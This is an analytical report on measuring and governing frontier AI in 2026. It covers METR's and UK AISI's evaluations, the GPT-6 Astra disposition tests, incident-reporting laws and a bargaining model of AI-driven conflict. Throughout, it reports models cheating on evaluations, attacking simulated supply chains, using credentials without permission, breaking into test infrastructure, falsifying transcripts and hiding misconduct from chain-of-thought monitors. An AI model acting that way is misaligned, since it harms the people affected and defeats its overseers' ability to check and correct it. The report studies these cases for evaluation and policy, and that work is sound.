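Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is the capability formula from psychological testing, with the logarithm of the time as the difficulty. Fitting means finding the values of h and β that best match the results. With h = 4 hours and β = 0.7, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

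The estimate is most reliable when the collection includes many tasks that the model usually fails. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the range of the data, and a few results can move that point a long way.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

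| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

An invented example shows how the rule for counting cheating can change the result. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks without cheating. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in 40% of attempts, cheats in 25% and fails in 35%. If the testers count cheating as failure, the model's time horizon, the task length at which its success curve crosses 50%, is about 8.5 hours. If they discard the attempts that involved cheating, the success rate on the 16-hour tasks becomes 53% and the horizon 21.5 hours. If they count cheating as success, the rate is 65% and the horizon 150 hours, more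 than nine times the length of the longest task.

None of these rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. The usual rule underestimates the horizon if the model cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating the horizon, so the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

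The usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But METR regards none of the values as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. Guessing this way is reasonable for a model released between two others, but would be least reliable for a model that broke the trend.

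METR also found Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring because it was easy to see and OpenAI had reported incidents to METR. This suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. The Hugging Face intrusion weakened this argument within weeks, because OpenAI had not been running its monitors on the tests where the intrusion began. METR added that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

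### Cheating in UK AISI's tests

On 21 July, UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating in its own cyber tests. The study defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model tested cheated in some runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates across 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview.

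Sol's cheating rate was therefore unremarkable among OpenAI's models in these tests, although it had stood out in METR's. With 475 runs, the confidence interval for Sol is roughly 10% to 16%, which is too wide to rank the three OpenAI models. METR also used different tasks, and it notes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so a rate measured on one set of tasks may not apply to another.

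UK AISI used an AI monitor to count cheating attempts. It checked the monitor against examples that people had identified, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often did not mention the cheating.

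One model tried to cheat on a task that was impossible because UK AISI had misconfigured it. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure, and set off a security alert. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also had tasks they could not complete.

The institute reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and it knows of no published score that a model raised by cheating. Outside evaluators often lack the time for such a review.

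### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The largest disagreement about Astra's abilities concerned ARC-AGI-3 and did not involve cheating. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, which penalises blind trial and error.

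Sol had scored only 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics, so it examined the benchmark's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could see a record of its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them.

OpenAI replaced this with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

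On 3 September, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which includes this kind of memory management. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the foundation that runs the benchmark, explains what each score is for:

- The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare when all have the same plain interface and must decide for themselves which notes to keep.
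- The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model plays with the memory functions its own developer designed for it.

The relevant comparison for whether Astra is better than Sol is 62.7% with 7.8%. Many reports compared 99.9% with 7.8%, and so credited the model with an improvement that came partly from the software. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that The Next Web's launch coverage did this. The 99.9% figure is more relevant to what Astra can do in OpenAI's products. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the standard one. The Provider Adapter harness was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the top score compared with $26,000.

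It is debatable which harness treats a model more like a human player. The people in ARC Prize's trials had no notepad, but they could remember their train of thought from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but does not claim that Astra matches human intelligence in general, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and clear goals.

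Results on hacking also depended on the choice of test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI, compared with 32% for Kimi K3. The test was therefore too easy to show the limits of Astra's abilities. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Astra nor the model it competed with solved any of the hardest tasks in a test of attacks on current commercial software and hardware.

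### What OpenAI found about Astra's dispositions

OpenAI treats Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which made it more important to know how the model would use that ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, and nearly all of the tests in it point that way. A test by UK AISI pointed in the opposite direction:

| Behaviour | Tester | Sol | Astra |
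|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted target outside its hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get round a monitor that has blocked an action | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round a warning or an access error | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Seriously oversteps in replayed programming work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsifies data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
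| Carries out a simulated supply-chain attack | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The test with the planted target closely resembles the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and put a second copy of the flag in a neighbouring system that the model had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked that system, even though it solved only 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to imitate this test, but its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere. The result is some evidence that the effect of this training carried over to a new situation.

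OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff and flagged actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

The halving of these flags is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI identified misconduct by reading the models' chains of thought. The system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and is better able to control what it writes there, so some of the drop could come from misconduct that the monitor didn't recognise. The planted-target test avoids this problem because it counts attacks on the target whatever the model wrote beforehand.

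Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. At the highest reasoning effort, the model mentioned in 50.6% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

### UK AISI's simulated supply-chain attack

A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people's systems depend on. UK AISI based its test on real cases in which AI models had attacked open-source projects. One such case occurred in its own tests that July, and in October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. OpenAI reports that Sol took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions in that incident and that another company's models took the rest.

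The test gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The scenario was simulated, with other AI models writing the responses of every tool and website, so Astra could not harm anyone. In some runs it submitted malicious code to an open-source project outside its task, invented identities to deceive the developers, or first made useful contributions to gain their trust.

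AISI published its results on 28 September and said in its summary that Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% and 6.3% and adds that the testers used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Customers get the filters, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the product would complete such an attack.

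Earlier results from the same test, reported in the system card, show how much the instructions matter. When the task did not mention whether the internet was in scope, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the task ruled it out more explicitly, Astra attacked in 2 of 500. If the later figure of 29.2% comes from a similar number of runs, it is too far from 12% to be due to chance, so UK AISI probably changed the set-up in between.

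In a subset of runs that were especially likely to produce an attack, Astra considered the scope in its chain of thought every time, and often went ahead. It asked the user for permission in 81% of runs, but in 27% it proceeded after receiving only automated messages.

### How both sets of results can be true

Differences in what each test prohibited explain much of the contradiction. In OpenAI's test with the monitor, Astra had just received a message that blocked its action, and it obeyed. It also nearly always obeyed in UK AISI's test when the task excluded the internet. It misbehaved mostly where the instructions didn't say whether an action was allowed. OpenAI's system card attributes most misconduct in programming to models assuming that an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. This doesn't explain every result, because Astra also left the planted target alone,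 though nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

Differences in skill may explain part of the rise from Sol to Astra. The Next Web's figures count completed attacks, which require skill at hacking and deception. If Sol tried as often as Astra but failed more, its lower rate would reflect weaker capability rather than a better disposition.

The models' suspicion that they are being tested could distort the two sets of results in opposite directions. It might make a model behave well in OpenAI's tests, where misconduct would count against it, but make an attack seem harmless in UK AISI's test. Astra often considered that the environment in UK AISI's test might be simulated, and the institute was still investigating how far this influenced Astra's actions. The institute noted that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated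 before going out of scope, so a model's belief that nothing is real offers limited reassurance.

Even if every figure were exact, whether Astra is safer than Sol would depend on how people use them. Suppose Astra oversteps in 0.063% of ordinary sessions and Sol in 0.135%, and that in sessions resembling UK AISI's test, both behave as they did in that test. Astra then oversteps less often overall if fewer than about one session in 320 resembles the test. If a supply-chain attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary overstep, the limit for Astra to do less harm overall falls to about one session in 32,000.

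On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The unfavourable results make GPT-6 Astra's good ones somewhat more credible, since OpenAI's testing could evidently produce both. They also mean that nobody could assume a new version would behave like the previous one.

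### Studying a few long tasks closely

One response to these problems is to run fewer tests and examine each more carefully. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an agent a long task in the real world, letting people help when it meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and then reading the record of what it did. The researchers had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable intervention after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The experiment cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to check repeatedly whether Apple had approved it.

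The method suits the problems METR had with Sol. A reader of the full record can see how an agent reached its result, so nobody has to choose one scoring rule for all shortcuts. For example, the agent invented a phone number for Apple's review, which a test that recorded only whether the app was published would have missed.

But at the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three, a single success rules out only success rates below 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests cannot rank models, because two runs of the same model may differ more than two models do. The records can also run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so AI tools have to do much of the reading and may miss things, as METR found at OpenAI. Testing a model's dispositions in a real setting gives it less reason to suspect a test, but any misconduct then affects real people. UK AISI used a simulation for its supply-chain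 test, accepting the risk that Astra would recognise it as one.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 benchmarks of unsafe behaviour, from reward hacking to ideological bias. It covers newer models than OpenAI's and UK AISI's autumn tests did, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

iAfrica reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in the reward-hacking test, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 followed at 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The test had only 25 scenarios, and by the rule of three, even a model that never reward-hacked in them could have a true rate of up to about 12%. The gap between Astra and the Claude models could therefore be chance, but the gap between these three models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too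 large to be explained that way.

The ranking changed when Gray Swan tested prompt injection, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. The rate was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Fakti.bg. A single safety score would hide these differences, and buyers need to know which failures would matter for their intended use.

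Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings. It also works with the companies it ranks, and it tested the first Astra's resistance to prompt injection with OpenAI before release. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model still came last on prompt injection. That ranking is a sign of independence, but it cannot show whether commercial ties influenced what Gray Swan chose to test.

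A public ranking gives developers a reason to improve, and Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes for a "race to the top", but it also gives them a reason to train for the ranking. Kapoor and colleagues point out that any task defined precisely enough for a benchmark can also be optimised for. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be stronger evidence if the model did equally well in scenarios its developer had never seen, and in a repeat of UK AISI's test with the scope left unstated.

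## Laws that oblige developers to report what they learn

In most of the cases so far, outsiders learned what a developer knew because the developer chose to tell them. Laws that require disclosure are recent. In July 2025, only China and the European Union obliged developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California enacted a disclosure law that September, followed by New York in December and Illinois in July 2026.

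### Four laws compared

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets out how they can comply. The three US state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, closely resemble one another. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it with California's SB 53, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. Dunne (2026) describes Illinois' SB 315 as the third part of what appears to be a coordinated set.

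| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| What they must report | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | As in California | As in California |
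| Authority and deadline | AI Office, "without undue delay"; under the Code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| What the public sees | Summaries of training data | Safety frameworks, a report on each new model, yearly incident totals | Safety frameworks | Safety frameworks |
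| Outside checks | The Commission may test the model itself | No dedicated power to test models or investigate incidents | An oversight office | An independent audit of safety practices |

KPMG gives the same definition of a reportable incident for all three states. California also requires developers to alert the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to Brookings, developers there must publish a summary of a frontier model's capabilities, intended uses and assessed risks before releasing or modifying it. California's law also protects whistleblowers inside AI companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). No other US jurisdiction requires an independent audit like the one in Illinois.

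### One intrusion under four laws

Suppose an AI agent is looking for a file and comes across another company's password. It logs in to that company's server, reads a few documents and leaves without hurting anyone or breaking anything.

The text of the AI Act probably doesn't require the developer to report this. The only category that might fit is serious harm to property, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that "property" seems to mean physical objects. But the Commission's guidelines and the Code add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of reportable incidents. Both mention models that copy their own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. Neither document binds the courts, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

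The developer would then have to decide whether the breach was serious. The institute lists features that made the Hugging Face intrusion serious, such as agents escaping their isolation, hundreds of agents taking part, and agents falsifying their own transcripts. A breach in which a single agent read a few documents would have none of these features. If the developer considered the breach serious, the Code would give it five days to report it after learning that its model was involved.

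Whether the Act requires a report also depends on which model the agent used. The Act covers models on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models that a company uses only internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion used an internal model. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two days before the attack began, and the institute thinks Sol's involvement was the more natural reason for a report. Once Sol's involvement had brought the incident under the Act, a useful report would have had to cover the internal model too. If the agents had used only the internal model, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the incident, even though it is the largest known of its kind.

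In California, the developer almost certainly would not have to report the hypothetical intrusion. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and catastrophic harm means 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. However, if the agent had deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, and the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer would have to report it within 15 days. The developer itself has to judge whether the risk was materially higher. New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so the result there should be the same, except that New York's deadline would be 72 hours.

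OpenAI's conduct suggests that these uncertainties matter. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, but not about an incident in May 2026 in which its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software repository. Some of these packages tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare case.

California's governor has ordered state agencies to recommend a broader definition that covers loss of control. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers report every autonomous cyberattack by a model and every case in which a model bypasses its developer's controls, even if no harm results. The developer might then have to report the hypothetical intrusion. The institute also wants the duty to cover all of a frontier developer's models, because more efficient training could soon produce dangerous models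 below the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations.

The institute also recommends that the law require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Otherwise, a company that monitors its agents poorly will have less to report.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Before that, it depended on what developers offered. In May, OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

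According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can now demand documents and, if they are insufficient, test the model itself. It can then order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's global annual turnover.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August. The Commission asked some of the leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and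 how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a first request can expect a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission was asking because it lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports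 that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. More than three months after the first requests, it had announced no findings.

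The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, since the agents escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest avoiding this problem by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the Act itself requires adversarial testing, so it would be odd if the Act didn't cover incidents during such tests. The proceedings may be the first real test of either argument.

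### Do developers promise to look for the unexpected?

Incident reports cover only what someone has noticed, so the EU's Code and SB 53 also rely on safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will find and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic the highest at 34% and Cohere the lowest at 8%.

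Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their commitments mostly covered a fixed list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer defines a dangerous level of ability in advance and tests whether its models are approaching it. Such tests would not have led OpenAI to look for flattery in GPT-4o or for a message board that its agents had built for themselves.

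The criterion for unknown risks mainly concerns open-ended red-teaming, so it doesn't measure what developers promise to do after release. But a developer with no process for finding new kinds of risk before release is unlikely to have promised one for afterwards. The scores also measure written commitments, and developers can do more or less than they promised. For example, OpenAI looked into the goblin habit although no framework required it to.

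Developers could make stronger commitments in their frameworks than they do now. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%. SB 53 may discourage stronger commitments because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. A company that writes that it "may consider" a pause is harder to fine than one that promises to pause under stated conditions. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" in most of the frameworks.

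### Models that stay inside the company

The Hugging Face intrusion showed how much a model can do without being on sale. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's Code asks developers to describe how they use a model in their own research. Charnock and colleagues point out in their paper on internal deployments that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies which facts a developer has to give. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a developer can also reveal less under SB 53 by assessing less, because it has to submit only the assessments it chooses to make.

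Besides details of how a company uses its internal models, Charnock and colleagues want it to disclose facts about three things:

- capabilities, such as benchmark scores, how the model relates to public ones, and what share of the company's computing for running models goes to those used internally
- safeguards, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors
- governance, such as which uses the company prohibits and how many employees have access

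A rise in the share of computing that a company reserves for its internal models would be an early sign that it was automating its own research, but outsiders cannot see that share from the product. Developers would update the benchmark scores every 90 days, or sooner if they made a major change to an internal model.

Some of these disclosures could do harm. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or the model itself, evade it. News that a company had shifted computing power to internal use could push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose giving summaries to the public and details to regulators and trusted outsiders, sometimes after a delay. They concede that this can't protect a company from regulators who dislike what they read.

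Outsiders can find problems that a developer has missed. For example, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found vulnerabilities that the company didn't know about. A written description of the system would probably not have revealed them.

### Objections and replies

R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53 could impose heavy compliance costs and expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. The shared definitions should limit the cost of complying in three states. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal rules that are at least as strict (text of the law on Counsel Stack), so developers may not have to report everything twice under a future federal law. Developers that train only models below the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations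 are exempt.

The risk of leaks is smaller for incident reports than for published frameworks, because the public in California sees only yearly totals. In the EU, developers must send documents through a platform designed to keep them confidential, according to the European Commission. The Institute for Law & AI worries that California shares too little, because the state cannot pass a report on to other developers whose models might fail in the same way. The institute suggests confidential alerts, which would warn those developers without informing attackers.

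Vague definitions are harder to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticises a proposed federal law, notes that nobody has settled which cyber incidents count as critical, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting them. The Institute for Law & AI proposes listing events that anyone can observe, such as a cyberattack by a model, instead of asking developers to estimate risk.

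But a broad list can produce more reports than an agency can read. In UK AISI's follow-up to the supply-chain incident, about 8% of the runs contained an unsanctioned action. If a developer had 100,000 similar runs a year and had to report every run with such an action, the agency would receive about 8,000 reports from that developer alone and could easily miss the few that mattered.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that how incident reports are sorted is one of the choices that will shape how well SB 53 works. They defend the law's basic design, in which companies decide how to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check that evidence. But they also say that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and more information about serious incidents. Since the report, one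 of its writers has moved to the state office that receives incident reports, another has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The contributors therefore know the law from the side of both the regulator and the companies, but some of them have a stake in it.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. It adds that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. That benefit is limited while the commitments remain as vague as Stelling and colleagues found them.

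Reports that nobody can check also give developers little reason to be candid. A company that considered only money would report an incident if

q · F > R

Here q is the chance that the authority would find out anyway, F is what the company would then lose, and R is the cost of reporting. Suppose a company has a turnover of $20 billion, so a 3% fine would be $600 million, and reporting would cost it $20 million in investigations and lost business. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the expected fine is $6 million, so silence is cheaper. At 5%, the expected fine is $30 million, so the company should report.

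Legislators can change either side of this comparison. Independent tests, audits and protection for whistleblowers raise q. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, signatories ask EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to verify what developers say about their computing and test results. The Institute for Law & AI would lower R with a "safe harbour" like the one in aviation, under which those who report are protected from sanctions. EU law already gives part of this protection, because a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A full safe harbour could go too far if it let a company escape the consequences of negligence by reporting it.

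## Why disagreement about a rival's system can lead to conflict

The EU and California can demand information from the developers they regulate, but no authority can make one country tell another what its AI systems can do. Governments have to estimate a rival's abilities from public claims, tests and espionage, and two governments can reach very different estimates of the same system. Such a disagreement can lead to a conflict that both would have preferred to avoid.

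### When no deal is possible

War is costly, so both sides would have been better off agreeing to its outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. In his model, countries A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p. If the whole stake is worth S and the costs of fighting are c_A and c_B, A can expect pS − c_A from a war and B can expect (1 − p)S − c_B.

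A prefers peace if its share is worth more than pS − c_A, and B prefers peace if A's share is worth less than pS + c_B. Because fighting causes losses, there is always a range of deals between these limits. In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Each expects $30 from a fight, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

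The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about p. Let p_A be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and p_B be B's estimate of A's chance. A wants at least p_A·S − c_A, and B will concede at most p_B·S + c_B. A peaceful split exists only if the first amount is no larger than the second, which means

p_A − p_B ≤ (c_A + c_B)/S

Suppose A and B are dividing a stake worth 100, and a war would do damage worth 10 to each side. They can reach a deal only if A's estimate of its chance of winning is no more than 0.2 above B's estimate of that chance. If A's estimate is 0.8 and B's is 0.5, A wants at least 70 but B offers at most 60, so there is no deal. Evidence that lowers A's estimate to 0.7 would make a split of 60 to 40 just acceptable to both. Evidence that raises B's estimate to 0.6 would also prevent the war, but A would get 70.

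Both sides could therefore gain by sharing what they know. But each also wants a good deal, so each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. If A demanded less whenever B claimed to be strong, B would always do so, and A would learn nothing from the claim. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

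A signal is more convincing if a weaker country would be unwilling to send it. Mobilising troops can be such a signal, but it also makes war more likely. A country may therefore have to risk war to show that it isn't bluffing.

War can break out even if both sides agree on p, the probability that A would win, because A may not know how costly war would be for B. Suppose the prize is worth 100, p is 0.5, and B's cost of war is equally likely to be 10 or 40. If A demands 60, B will accept in either case. If A demands 90, B will accept only if its cost is 40. Otherwise they fight, and A can expect 40. Demanding 90 gives A an average of 65, so A does better by accepting a 50% risk of war than by demanding 60.

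### What a new AI system does to the estimates

A new AI system can change the two sides' estimates by different amounts. Suppose A and B both put A's chance at 0.5 until a company in A builds a system that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. After secret tests, A's government raises its estimate to 0.75. B's government has seen only the company's announcement, which it suspects is marketing, and raises its estimate to 0.52. The gap is 0.23, just too wide for a deal. B would have conceded more if it had seen convincing test results, and A would have demanded less if the tests were misleading and it had known this.

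Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so he attributes their disagreements to private information. He accepts that real analysts may also disagree because the world is complicated, but doesn't count this as a fully rational explanation. Both causes apply to AI. For example, DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about how far V4 Pro lagged behind American models, partly because they chose different tests. Governments would then have to estimate how such a lag would affect their chances of winning a conflict, with little experience to guide them.

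A country can also be wrong about its own system, as some of Anthropic's staff were about Mythos Preview in its first weeks. In a dispute between countries, such a mistake could prevent a deal as effectively as a bluff. Estimates can change late and suddenly, as they did when investors reacted to DeepSeek's R1 a month after the training cost became public.

A demonstration could bring the estimates closer, but it may weaken the country that gives it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. According to Fearon, Japan had much better intelligence about Russia's forces and knew how far its own army had improved. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about that army. Japan might have been more convincing if it had explained how it planned to win, but that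 would have helped Russia prepare.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe a trade-off between revealing a secret capability for political advantage and concealing it to keep it effective in war. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the adversary is unlikely to be able to counter it.

A software vulnerability is easy to counter once the other side knows about it. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.8 while it keeps a vulnerability secret, and 0.6 once B has seen a demonstration and patched the flaw. With the same stake and costs as before, A can expect 70 from fighting now. After the demonstration, a peaceful split would give A between 50 and 70. A would therefore gain nothing by demonstrating the vulnerability, even though doing so would make peace possible.

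An AI system that can find many more vulnerabilities changes this calculation. If revealing one lowers A's chance only to 0.78, a peaceful split would give A between 68 and 88, so A could gain from a demonstration. But B would learn that its software probably contained more flaws and could start looking for them. If A let B question the system directly to prove that the demonstration was genuine, B could train its own model on the answers.

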